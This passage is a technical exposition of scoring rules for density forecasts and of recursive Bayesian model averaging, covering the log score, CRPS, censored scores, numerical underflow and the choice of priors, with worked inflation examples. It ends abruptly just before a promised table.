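A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only score that is both local and proper. Geweke and Amisano credit the result for a finite number of outcomes to de Finetti and Savage (1963) and Shuford and colleagues (1966). Bernardo proved it for continuous variables in 1979.

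The logarithm comes from requiring that honesty always be the forecaster's best report. Let $s(p_i)$ be the score when outcome $i$ occurs and the forecaster had given it probability $p_i$, and let $s$ be differentiable. A forecaster with beliefs $q_1, \dots, q_m$ chooses the report that maximises the expected score $\sum q_i s(p_i)$. At the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so $q_i s'(p_i)$ is the same for every $i$. If the honest report is always best, $q_i s'(q_i)$ must also be the same for every $i$, whatever the beliefs. When there are at least three outcomes, any two probabilities that sum to less than one can occur together, so $u\,s'(u)$ must equal the same constant $c$ for all $u$. Then $s'(u) = c/u$, so $s(u)$ is $c \ln u$ plus a constant.

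With only two outcomes, if one has probability $u$, the other has probability $1-u$, so the condition is weaker and other scores satisfy it. One is the Brier score, $-(1-u)^2$, which meteorologists use for forecasts such as the chance of rain.

A local score is practical because the forecaster records only one number per model and period, and the numbers are easy to interpret. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that a difference of ln 2 between two log scores always means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the density of the other. The scores also have a gambling interpretation. If a bookmaker sets fair odds using model B, and a gambler spreads all their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to model A's probabilities, the gambler's wealth is multiplied each period by the ratio of A's density to B's at the outcome.

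Bernardo thought locality was a reasonable demand in itself, since a scientist's conclusions should be judged by the probability they gave to the truth. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that depend on distance from the outcome. Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of 0.4 to inflation between 2 and 3 percent. The first puts the remaining 0.6 on 3 to 4 percent, and the second puts it on 8 to 9 percent. If inflation turns out to be between 2 and 3 percent, their log scores are the same, but a central bank that acted on the second forecast would have made a much worse mistake.

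This objection matters less than it might seem for a single regression. A normal or Student t density falls steadily on either side of its centre, so a forecast centred close to the outcome gets a higher score than the same forecast centred further away. The objection is stronger when the forecast density has several peaks.

Local scores can also go wrong when the data are rounded. Statistical agencies often publish inflation to one decimal place, so a forecaster could put very narrow spikes of density at values such as 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and get a very high log score without knowing anything about inflation. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005. Ordinary regressions avoid it because their densities are smooth. For other forecasts, the remedy is to score the probability of the whole rounding interval.

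### What one surprise does to the weights

Suppose models A and B both forecast inflation of 2 percent. Model A claims a standard deviation of 0.5 and model B claims 1.5. If inflation is 2.2, A's density is 0.737 and B's is 0.264, which favours A by 2.8 to 1. If inflation is 4.0, A's density is 0.00027 and B's is 0.109, which favours B by about 408 to 1. For a forecast error of $e$, the difference between the log scores is

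$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \ln 3 - 1.78\,e^2 ,$$

so the models tie when the error is about 0.79.

A's weight relative to the other model's can rise by at most a factor of 3 in one quarter, but it can fall by any factor. With equal initial weights, five quarters of 2.2 percent inflation would raise A's weight to 0.994. A single quarter at 4.0 percent would then cut it to 0.29, and it would take nearly six more quarters at 2.2 percent to reverse that loss. If inflation had been 5.0 percent instead, the density ratio would have been about 3 million to 1 against A, and the recovery would have taken more than fourteen quarters.

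The usual reply is that a penalty this large for A is justified. A's density implies that an error of two points or more happens about once in 16,000 quarters, or roughly 4,000 years, while B's implies that it happens in 18 percent of quarters. One such error is strong evidence that A is overconfident, and someone who relied on A to judge the risk of high inflation would have been badly misled. Overconfidence also lowers the average score more than vagueness does, as the earlier comparison of narrow and wide densities showed.

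This reply is convincing when the surprise reflects a risk the model should have included. It is weaker when the outcome is a data error, or when the forecaster mainly cares about ordinary conditions. Suppose A's density is exactly right in nine quarters out of ten, and in the remaining one a shock produces errors with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared error is then 0.625, and B has a slightly higher expected log score than A.

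Often the best solution is to repair the density and keep the score. If model A used a Student t density with five degrees of freedom and the same scale of 0.5, it would still beat B by 2.6 to 1 at an outcome of 2.2. At 4.0 it would lose by only 11 to 1, a loss that two or three ordinary quarters would offset.

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports a further criticism, made by Selten in 1998, that the log score is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast. Few people could say whether a rare event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but if it happens, the first forecast gets ten times the predictive likelihood of the second. A model that gave the outcome a density of zero gets a log score of minus infinity, and under the multiplicative rule its weight falls to zero and stays there.

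### The continuous ranked probability score

The best-known alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is standard in weather forecasting. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution function $F(x)$, the probability of an outcome no higher than $x$, with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2 dx .$$

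Lower values are better. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, has the same units as the variable, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Gneiting and Raftery give a formula for normal densities, which produces these scores for the two models:

| Outcome | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | −0.31 | −1.33 | 0.148 | 0.361 |
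| 4.0 | −8.23 | −2.21 | 1.718 | 1.281 |

Under the CRPS, A leads by 0.213 in an ordinary quarter and trails by 0.437 after the surprise, so about two ordinary quarters offset that loss. A larger surprise would make little difference, because far from the centre both models' scores rise one for one with the error, and B's advantage from a single outcome cannot exceed 0.564. In the example where A is right nine times out of ten, A leads clearly, with an expected CRPS of 0.39 against 0.49 for B.

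Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts show the same contrast. The CRPS was best when the standard deviation was 1.62 times the spread of the five runs, close to the 1.55 that the average errors suggested, while the log score was best at 2.41. A likely reason is that the five runs agree by chance on some days, which makes the spread far too small, and the log score penalises those days heavily.

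The CRPS penalises overconfidence less than the log score does, which is not always desirable. Du compares densities that are too wide and too narrow by the same factor when the truth is normal. The wide density has the better expected log score, but the narrow one has the better expected CRPS. If the factor is two, the narrow density's expected CRPS exceeds the best possible value by half as much as the wide density's does. Someone setting aside reserves against a bad outcome would probably prefer the log score's ranking.

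Du also constructs cases in which the CRPS gives odd answers. For any forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the median. A forecast with two separate peaks and no probability between them can therefore get its best CRPS from an outcome in the gap. In Du's example, such a forecast scores better than a rival that gave the outcome a high density. The ranking can also change when the variable is transformed. In another example, for wind speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, the CRPS ranks two forecasts of speed in the opposite order from the equivalent forecasts of wind power, which is proportional to the cube of speed. Log score differences stay the same under any smooth, one-to-one transformation.

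### Scores that focus on the tails

Some forecasters care mostly about one part of the distribution, such as inflation above 3 percent. If the score ignored outcomes below 3, a forecaster could improve it by putting all the probability above 3. Diks and colleagues solved this with the censored likelihood score. It equals the log density when the outcome falls in the region of interest, and otherwise the log of the total probability that the forecast gave to values outside that region.

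In the example, A gives a probability of 0.977 to inflation below 3 percent and B gives 0.748. Under the censored score, an outcome of 2.2 favours A by only 1.3 to 1, while an outcome of 4.0 still favours B by 408 to 1. It would take 22 ordinary quarters to offset one outcome of 4.0. The censored score is therefore even more sensitive to tail events than the log score. This is useful for a forecaster who cares more about those events, but it does not help one who worries about outliers.

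No proper score can completely verify the shape of a tail, because rare events have little effect on an average score. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the first.

### Updating the weights with another score

Replacing the log score raises the question of how to turn scores into weights. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a general form of Bayesian updating in 2016 that replaces the likelihood with the exponential of a negative loss. Applied to model weights, it becomes

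$$w_{k,t} \;\propto\; w_{k,t-1}\,\exp\{\eta\,S(p_k, y_t)\} ,$$

where $S$ is any score for which higher is better and $\eta$ is a positive scale factor. With the log score and $\eta = 1$, this is the ordinary rule of multiplying each weight by the predictive likelihood.

Other scores have no natural value of $\eta$. The CRPS, for example, is in percentage points, so recording inflation as a proportion would divide every score by 100 and require an $\eta$ 100 times as large to give the same weights. One option is to choose $\eta$ so that an ordinary quarter has the same effect as it does under the log score. In the example, using the negative of the CRPS with an $\eta$ of 4.8 favours A by 2.8 to 1 at 2.2, and favours B by about 8 to 1 at 4.0, compared with 408 to 1 under the log score. Keeping the log score and lowering $\eta$ would not have the same result, because it also weakens the effect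 of ordinary quarters. An $\eta$ of 0.5 reduces 408 to 20 but also reduces 2.8 to 1.7, so it still takes nearly six ordinary quarters to offset the quarter at 4.0.

Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier developed the approach for forecasting in *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019). They put a prior on a class of predictive densities, which can include weighted combinations of models, and update it with a score chosen to match the forecaster's purpose. In later work, *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021), the scale factor comes from a preliminary step that uses measures of predictive accuracy. (The loss discounting framework also allows general scores, while giving less influence to old ones.)

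### When optimising a score improves forecasts by that score

It seems obvious that a forecaster who will be judged by the CRPS should also use it to fit the model or choose the weights. The review *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022) reports that this approach, called focused prediction, often beats the likelihood-based forecast on the chosen score when the model is wrong. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020), Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues investigated when this happens. They fitted the same model by maximising the log score, the CRPS or one of four censored scores, then evaluated each version by all six scores on 5,000 new observations.

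When the model was correct, the choice of score made almost no difference. The average log scores of all six versions lay within 0.01 of one another. This is expected because every proper score leads to the true density given enough data.

But when the simulated data had much thicker tails than the model allowed, each version performed best on the score used to fit it. On the score for the lowest 10 percent of outcomes, the version fitted to that score averaged −0.520, against −0.568 for the version fitted by the log score. It predicted other outcomes poorly, and its average log score was 0.42 lower than the other version's. When the tails were only slightly thick, its advantage in the lowest 10 percent shrank to 0.001.

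However, a specialised score can help a wrong model only if the model is flexible enough to respond to it. When Martin and colleagues fixed the model's mean at zero, the score's advantage nearly vanished, even with very thick tails, because the fitting procedure could no longer shift the density towards the tail that mattered. Versions fitted to the upper tail then did marginally better in the lower tail than versions fitted to the lower tail.

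Combining models reduced the gains from specialised scores. Martin and colleagues also fitted linear pools of three simple models, using each score in turn to choose both the coefficients and the weights. When the simulated errors were normal or Student t, the log score version performed best on all six scores. The specialised versions did better only when the errors were strongly skewed, a feature none of the three models had. Pooling makes the forecast more flexible and so less wrong, which leaves less for a specialised score to correct. The log score also tends to give more precise estimates when the model is nearly right.

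Their results for daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, were more favourable to specialised scores. The test covered 3,560 trading days from 2006 to 2020, including the financial crisis and the first months of the pandemic. Fitting a model with changing volatility to the worst 10 percent of returns raised its average score for that region from −0.359 to −0.337, and fitting a pool of three models the same way raised the pool's score from −0.366 to −0.348. But this fitting again greatly lowered the volatility model's average log score, from −1.57 to −2.26.

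These experiments changed the coefficients along with the weights, so they do not show how much a different score would improve the weights alone. They suggest that the log score is a sensible default for a reasonably good set of models, and that another score is worth trying when the forecaster has a specific purpose and the models have a known fault. Krüger's 2012 draft, *Jensen's Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools*, also found that linear pools perform well under the CRPS as well as the log score. In their 2025 review, Waghmare and Ziegel cite recent theoretical guarantees for combinations fitted by the CRPS, but note that few people have used the scores designed for extreme events to estimate models rather than to evaluate them.

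## The recursive update and its equality with Bayesian posterior odds

The weighting rule repeats one short calculation every period. When the forecaster uses full predictive densities and scores every observation, the weights equal the posterior probabilities that Bayesian model averaging would compute from the whole data set at once. The rule also has a guarantee on its log score that holds even if every model is wrong.

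### One pass through the algorithm

Let $w_{k,t}$ be the weight of model $k$ after outcome $t$. The forecaster starts from initial weights $w_{k,0}$, which are the models' prior probabilities. Raftery and colleagues set each of them to $1/K$. Every period then has the same five steps:

1. Compute each model's predictive density, $p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1})$.
2. Publish the combined density, $p_C(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) = \sum_k w_{k,t-1}\,p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1})$.
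3. Observe the outcome and evaluate every model's density at it.
4. Multiply each weight by that model's density and rescale the weights to sum to one:

$$w_{k,t} = \frac{w_{k,t-1}\;p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1})}{\sum_{j} w_{j,t-1}\;p_j(y_t \mid y^{t-1})} .$$

5. Update the coefficients of every model with the new outcome.

The denominator in step 4 is the combined density at the outcome, so a model gains weight when its own density there was higher and loses weight when it was lower. Step 5 applies to all the models, including those with almost no weight, so a low-weight model continues to be updated and can regain weight if its forecasts improve.

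The calculation is fast because it doesn't reprocess old data. On a 2005 laptop, Raftery and colleagues needed about two milliseconds per model for each sample. At that speed, a quarterly update of all 16,384 inflation regressions would take roughly half a minute, or somewhat longer because many of those regressions are larger.

Outcomes sometimes arrive late. In the rolling mill, the gauge measured the strip's thickness 24 samples, or about a metre, after the strip had left the rollers. Raftery and colleagues therefore used the latest weights and coefficients they had, which were 24 samples old.

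### An example with two models and three outcomes

Two models start with equal weights. Model 1 assigns densities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05 to the three outcomes, and model 2 assigns them 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20.

| Outcome | Density, model 1 | Density, model 2 | Weight of model 1 before | Combined density | Weight of model 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.667 |
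| Second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.283 | 0.706 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.706 | 0.094 | 0.375 |

After the first outcome, the products of weight and density are 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so model 1's new weight is 0.20/0.30 = 0.667. The second outcome was slightly more likely under model 1 than under model 2, which raises the weight to 0.706. The third was unlikely under model 1, and the weight falls to 0.375.

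A poor forecast lowers a model's weight only after the outcome is observed. Model 1 had its highest weight just before its worst forecast, so the published density for the third outcome was only 0.094, less than half of model 2's.

The rescaling in each period cancels out of the final weights. With equal initial weights, a model's final weight is the product of its densities divided by the sum of both models' products. Model 1's three densities multiply to 0.006 and model 2's to 0.010, so model 1's final weight is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.010) = 0.375.

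### Why computers should work with logarithms

Products of many densities soon become too small for a computer to store. Double-precision arithmetic rounds any positive number below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, which is called underflow. If the three outcomes in the example kept repeating, both models' products would reach zero within 500 periods, and the weights would become zero divided by zero. A steel strip moving at one metre per second supplies 500 samples in 20 seconds.

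Rescaling in every period keeps the leading model's weight away from zero, but the other models' weights can still underflow to zero and stay there. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, warn that this can make the recursion settle permanently on the wrong model.

The remedy is to store each model's initial log weight plus its total log score,

$$\ell_{k,t} = \ln w_{k,0} + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\ln p_k(y_s \mid y^{s-1}) ,$$

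and to convert these numbers to weights only when a forecast is due. The program first subtracts the largest of them, $m_t$, from all the others:

$$w_{k,t} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{k,t}-m_t)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_{j,t}-m_t)} .$$

Subtracting the same number from every $\ell$ leaves the weights unchanged. In the example, the total log scores are −5.116 and −4.605. Subtracting the larger from both gives −0.511 and 0, whose exponentials are 0.6 and 1, so the weights are again 0.375 and 0.625.

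The largest exponential is now always one, so nothing can overflow and the denominator cannot be zero. Terms can still underflow, but *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) explains that this does no harm unless the lost terms add up to a significant part of the sum. A model whose weight underflows keeps its stored logarithm, so it can regain weight later. The program should compute the log density directly from its formula, because a density that has already rounded to zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, and the model could then never regain weight.

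Raftery and colleagues protected against underflow by instead adding a small constant, 0.001/K, to every weight before each forecast. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, suggest the logarithmic method as an alternative. They also cite Yusupova and colleagues, who found that the constant often critically affects how the weights move, although most later work dropped it.

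Besides fixing an arithmetic problem, the constant keeps each weight above about 0.0005 when there are two models. A model at that minimum needs evidence of only about 2,000 to 1 in its favor to reach equal weight. Under the exact rule, a model that trails by 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 needs evidence of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. A forecaster may prefer the faster recovery, but with the constant the weights are no longer posterior probabilities.

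### Why the weights are posterior probabilities

The posterior probability of model $k$ is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood,

$$p_k(y^T) = \int p_k(y^T \mid \theta)\,p_k(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

A model's marginal likelihood measures how well the model fits all the data, and it equals the product of the model's one-step-ahead predictive densities.

The proof starts from one such density, which averages over the posterior distribution of the parameters. That posterior is $p_k(y^{t-1}\mid\theta)\,p_k(\theta)/p_k(y^{t-1})$, so

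$$p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) = \int p_k(y_t \mid \theta, y^{t-1})\,\frac{p_k(y^{t-1}\mid\theta)\,p_k(\theta)}{p_k(y^{t-1})}\,d\theta = \frac{p_k(y^{t})}{p_k(y^{t-1})} .$$

Each predictive density is thus the ratio of two successive marginal likelihoods. When the forecaster multiplies the densities together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) = p_k(y^T) .$$

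This is the chain rule of probability. Raftery and colleagues credit Dawid with pointing out its role here in 1984. In a regression, all these densities are conditional on the predictor values, so the marginal likelihood describes only the outcomes.

A biased-coin model of inflation gives a quick check. Suppose inflation rises in each period with probability $\theta$, and the prior on $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If inflation rises twice and then fails to rise, the model's probabilities for these outcomes, each given the earlier ones, are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. Integrating the likelihood over the prior, $\int_0^1 \theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta$, also gives 1/12.

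Unrolling the recursion from the first period to the last gives

$$w_{k,T} = \frac{w_{k,0}\prod_{t} p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1})}{\sum_j w_{j,0}\prod_{t} p_j(y_t \mid y^{t-1})} = \frac{w_{k,0}\;p_k(y^T)}{\sum_j w_{j,0}\;p_j(y^T)} ,$$

and the last expression is Bayes' theorem. In the example, 0.006 and 0.010 are the two marginal likelihoods. The posterior odds of model 1 against model 2 are 0.6 to 1, the same as the ratio of the final weights.

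The model with the highest marginal likelihood therefore also has the best one-step-ahead forecasting record under the log score. *Efficient Approximations for the Marginal Likelihood of Incomplete Data* (2013) makes this point about networks of related variables. A forecaster who distrusts Bayesian model probabilities can arrive at the same weights by using forecasting records.

### Bayes factors as sums of log score differences

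The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and its logarithm is the sum of the period-by-period differences between the models' log scores:

$$\ln\frac{p_1(y^T)}{p_2(y^T)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\ln p_1(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) - \ln p_2(y_t \mid y^{t-1})\Bigr] .$$

In the example, the differences are 0.693, 0.182 and −1.386. They sum to −0.511, so the Bayes factor is exp(−0.511), or 0.6. With equal prior probabilities, the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds. Otherwise, the forecaster multiplies it by the prior odds to get the posterior odds.

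A running total of these differences is useful because it shows when the evidence arose. Here the first two outcomes favour model 1 by 2.4 to 1 and the third favours model 2 by 4 to 1, so all the evidence against model 1 comes from one observation. You could not see this from the overall Bayes factor of 0.6 alone. The total evidence is also weak by a convention that Raftery and colleagues take from Harold Jeffreys, under which odds between 1/3 and 3 are "worth no more than a bare mention".

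### When the equality is exact

The equality holds only if each predictive density averages over the model's full posterior distribution, as the integral in the proof does. Geweke and Amisano point out that the total log score equals the log marginal likelihood for full Bayesian densities, but not for densities that plug in estimated parameters. Raftery and colleagues give the name "recursive model averaging" to the version of their algorithm without forgetting, and present it as a way to compute standard BMA. Strictly, this version is an approximation, because it treats the estimated error variance as known.

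Simulation can also break the equality. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2026) shows that averaging a density over posterior draws gives an unbiased estimate of the density but a downward-biased estimate of its logarithm. With many draws, the bias is about minus half the relative variance of the density estimate. The bias grows exponentially with the squared distance between the outcome and the centre of the forecast, because only a few extreme draws give an outlier appreciable density.

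For the earlier regression whose full predictive density was N(1.0, 0.41), their formula implies that an estimate of the log density from 100 independent draws of the coefficient would be too low on average by about 0.001 for an outcome of 1.5 and by roughly 0.4 for an outcome of 3.5. The larger bias would cut the model's odds by a third. Gustafsson and Villani found errors of this kind large enough to change the ranking of models. They recommend using the chain rule in reverse, by estimating the marginal likelihoods with a method designed for that purpose and then subtracting their logs to get the log score for any stretch of data.

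The priors must be proper, meaning that they integrate to one. A flat prior over all possible coefficients integrates to infinity, so it can be multiplied by any positive constant without changing what it expresses. The first predictive density is then multiplied by the same constant. These arbitrary constants do not generally cancel when the models have different numbers of coefficients, which leaves their Bayes factor undefined. Proper but very vague priors make the Bayes factor well defined, though they can still strongly affect it through the first few predictive densities.

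The equality requires the factors for all observations, starting with the first, because leaving out the early ones gives a different quantity. It also requires $\alpha$ to equal one, so that the models' past performance is not discounted. The other forgetting factor, $\lambda$, can be lower. Raftery and colleagues note that a $\lambda$ below one defines a legitimate model with drifting coefficients, and the chain rule applies to that model as to any other.

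The identity also requires one-step-ahead forecasts. A central bank that scores its forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead cannot multiply their predictive densities to get a marginal likelihood, because each density is computed without the three outcomes just before its target date. In *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues divide the Bayes factor in this case into a part that measures how well the models forecast at the longer horizon and a part that measures the effect of updating them with new data.

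### The order of the observations

Posterior odds depend on the data as a whole, so the final weights should not depend on the order in which independent observations arrive. Suppose first that the two models in the example have fixed coefficients, so each model gives an outcome the same density whenever it arrives. If the third outcome comes first, followed by the other two, model 1's weight goes from 0.500 to 0.200, 0.333 and then 0.375. In the original order, it went from 0.500 to 0.667, 0.706 and then the same final value, 0.375.

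When a model learns from the data, the order of the outcomes also affects their individual predictive densities. Suppose the outcomes are independent draws from N(θ, 1), with a prior of N(0, 1) for θ. If the outcomes are 1 and then 2, their predictive densities are 0.220 and 0.154. If 2 comes first, its density is 0.104, but observing it moves the mean of the next forecast to 1, so the density of the second outcome is 0.326. The product of the two densities is 0.0338 in either order.

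The product of plug-in densities depends on the order of the data. In this example, it is 0.0313 for the first order and 0.0215 for the second. The order in which the data were entered could therefore determine whether a rival model scores higher.

In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) prove that the log score is essentially the only score whose running total never depends on the order of exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. They use this property to connect the marginal likelihood with cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the model's average log scores over all possible training sets of each size, from no observations to all but one.

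For the three coin outcomes, the average log score is −0.693 with no training data, −0.868 after training on one outcome, and −0.924 after training on two. These averages sum to −2.485, the logarithm of 1/12. The first term depends entirely on the prior, which is one reason forecasters often set aside a training sample.

Most economic data have a natural order. When last quarter's inflation is a predictor of this quarter's, a forecaster cannot shuffle the quarters without changing the model, so invariance to order has no practical use. It does matter for cross-sectional data, and it confirms that a model's temporary lead in the weights has no lasting effect under the exact rule.

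### Which predictors matter

With thousands of regressions, individual weights are hard to interpret. *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (2016) notes that even the best model may have a very small posterior probability, and recommends looking at predictors instead. A predictor's posterior inclusion probability is the sum of the weights of the models that contain it. With fourteen candidate predictors, each appears in 8,192 of the 16,384 regressions.

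Consider a smaller case with two predictors, unemployment and survey expectations:

| Predictors in the model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Unemployment only | 0.40 |
| Survey only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.30 |

Unemployment has an inclusion probability of 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and the survey has 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. These sums change with the weights every period, and a plot of them over time shows when a predictor became more or less useful.

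Selecting a single model by inclusion probabilities can also give a different result from selecting the one with the highest weight. Here, the model with the highest weight uses only unemployment, while the median probability model uses both predictors. Barbieri and Berger define the median probability model in *Optimal predictive model selection* as the one containing every predictor with an inclusion probability of at least 1/2. They show that for normal linear regressions it is often the best single model for prediction, even when another has a higher posterior probability.

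Similar predictors can make these sums misleading. Suppose two series carry almost the same information about the labour market. Models with only the first series might have a total weight of 0.47, those with only the second 0.47, those with both 0.02 and those with neither 0.04. Each series then has an inclusion probability of 0.49, so the median probability model leaves out both, although the probability that at least one belongs is 0.96. Joint inclusion probabilities, which add up the weights of models containing particular combinations of predictors, reveal the problem.

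### How the initial weights matter

The prior odds enter the posterior odds once, as a constant factor. If model 1 had started the three-outcome example with a weight of 0.8, its prior odds of 4 to 1 times the Bayes factor of 0.6 would have given posterior odds of 2.4 to 1 and a final weight of 0.706 instead of 0.375. The prior matters less over a long record, because the evidence accumulates while the prior odds stay the same, but this can take a long time. A model whose log score is higher by 0.05 per quarter on average needs about 53 quarters to overcome prior odds of 14 to 1 against it.

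Equal weights strongly favor mid-sized models. With fourteen candidate predictors, they put 82 percent of the prior probability on models with five to nine predictors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) suggests that forecasters choose the prior inclusion probability to match the number of predictors they expect.

That survey also describes a more flexible option that treats the inclusion probability as unknown and gives it a beta distribution, which is defined between zero and one. If this distribution is uniform, the best-known choice, every model size from zero to fourteen has the same prior probability, 1/15, which the models of that size share equally. *Model Prior Distribution for Variable Selection in Linear Regression Models* (2015) points out that each predictor still has a prior inclusion probability of 1/2, as it does under equal model weights.

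Under the beta prior, a regression with one predictor starts with 1/14 of the weight of the regression with none. This compensates for there being fourteen such regressions, any of which could predict well by chance. Equal weights do not correct for this. Other beta distributions favour small models more strongly. For example, Beta(1, $p$) for $p$ candidate predictors, which *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (2025) lists among the common choices, would lower the expected number of predictors here from seven to about 0.9.

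None of these priors accounts for predictors that are nearly the same. If four of the fourteen series were close copies of one another, equal model weights would imply a prior probability of 1 − 1/16, or 94 percent, that at least one of them belongs in the model, compared with 50 percent for a series with no copies. The information in the copied series would get this advantage only because several agencies happen to publish it. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) analyses this effect. A forecaster can avoid it by treating the four series as a group and dividing one series' prior probability among them.

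### A guarantee that needs no true model

Posterior probabilities are natural weights if one of the models generated the data, which economists rarely believe. They can also be justified without that assumption, because if all $K$ models start with equal weights, the total log score of the combined density is at most $\ln K$ below that of the best model for any sequence of outcomes.

To prove this, let $Z_t$ be the weighted sum of the models' products up to period $t$,

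$$Z_t = \sum_{k} w_{k,0}\prod_{s=1}^{t}p_k(y_s \mid y^{s-1}) ,$$

with $Z_0 = 1$. Before outcome $t$, each model's weight is its own term in $Z_{t-1}$ divided by $Z_{t-1}$. The combined density at the outcome is therefore $Z_t/Z_{t-1}$, and multiplying these ratios over all periods gives $Z_T$. Since every term in the sum is positive, $Z_T$ is at least as large as the best model's term alone:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_C(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) \;=\; Z_T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\,\max_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_k(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) .$$

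Taking logarithms completes the proof. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents this argument for arbitrary sequences of outcomes. For unequal initial weights, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the corresponding upper bound of $\ln(1/w_{k,0})$ on the loss relative to any model $k$.

The result has an investment analogy. Suppose an investor divides a sum of money equally among $K$ funds and never moves it again. The investor ends with at least $1/K$ of what the whole sum would have been worth in the best fund. If each fund's value is multiplied every period by the corresponding model's density, the fund's share of the portfolio is the model's weight.

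In the example, the product of the combined density's values is 0.300 × 0.283 × 0.094 = 0.008, the average of the two models' products, 0.006 and 0.010. The combination's total log score is therefore ln(0.010/0.008) = 0.223 lower than that of Model 2, the better model. The largest possible gap is ln 2 = 0.693.

Waxman and colleagues show that this loss always equals the logarithm of the best model's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. Here that is ln(0.625/0.5), again 0.223. The loss approaches the limit only as the best model's weight approaches one. It cannot be negative, because an average of products cannot exceed the largest of them. Over the whole record, the recursive combination therefore never has a higher log score than the single model that turns out to be best.

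The limit grows slowly with the number of models; doubling the number adds at most 0.69. For all 16,384 inflation regressions, the limit is 9.7, or about 0.06 per quarter over 160 quarters. Over a short record, however, it may be too loose to be useful.

The proof does not depend on how the densities were produced, so the guarantee also covers plug-in densities and forecasts based on judgement. It requires the exact update, without discounting or an added constant. The guarantee applies only to the log score, so it sets no similar limit on squared forecast errors. It also does not ensure a good combination if all the models are poor.

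The guarantee is still stronger than any available to a forecaster who always uses the model with the best record so far. For example, suppose model A gives the outcome a density of 0.1 and model B gives it 0.4 in odd periods, and the values are reversed in even periods. If the forecaster uses A when the models are tied, they pick the model with 0.1 every time. After 20 periods their total log score is 13.9 below that of either model, and the gap keeps growing. The recursive combination has densities of 0.25 and 0.16 in each pair of periods. Their product is 0.04, the same as each model's, so after 20 periods the combination has the same total log score as either model.

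But a forecaster who had kept the weights at one half throughout would have had a combined density of 0.25 in every period and a total log score 4.5 higher than that of the recursive combination. The guarantee still holds, because it is relative to the best single model, not the best mixture of models. In the investment analogy, keeping the weights fixed corresponds to moving money between the funds every period to restore the original shares, which can earn more than any fund alone.

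Algorithms designed to match the best fixed mixture have weaker guarantees. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) proves that one such algorithm's loss exceeds the mixture's by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of periods. With two models and 160 quarters, that limit is about 30, whereas the recursive update's loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most 0.693.

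## Weights from a held-out sample and how they depart from posterior odds

Posterior odds depend on every forecast a model has made, including the first few, which reflect the prior more than the model's skill. If the prior is vague, those first forecasts can outweigh decades of later evidence. A forecaster can avoid this by using the early data only to estimate the models and the later data to score them, but the resulting weights are no longer posterior probabilities.

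### How a vague prior distorts the odds

Suppose that quarterly changes in inflation are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Model 0 fixes their mean at zero. Model 1 estimates the mean, starting from a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. After $T$ observations with average $\bar y$, the Bayes factor in favour of model 1 is

$$\frac{p_1(y^T)}{p_0(y^T)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+T\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{T\bar y^2}{2}\cdot\frac{T\tau^2}{1+T\tau^2}\right).$$

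As $\tau^2$ grows, the exponential approaches a fixed limit while the fraction in front of it falls to zero. A vague enough prior therefore makes the odds favour model 0, whatever the data.

Suppose 100 observations average 0.3, which is three standard errors from zero, and the first one is also 0.3. The table splits the Bayes factor into the part from the first observation and the part from the other 99.

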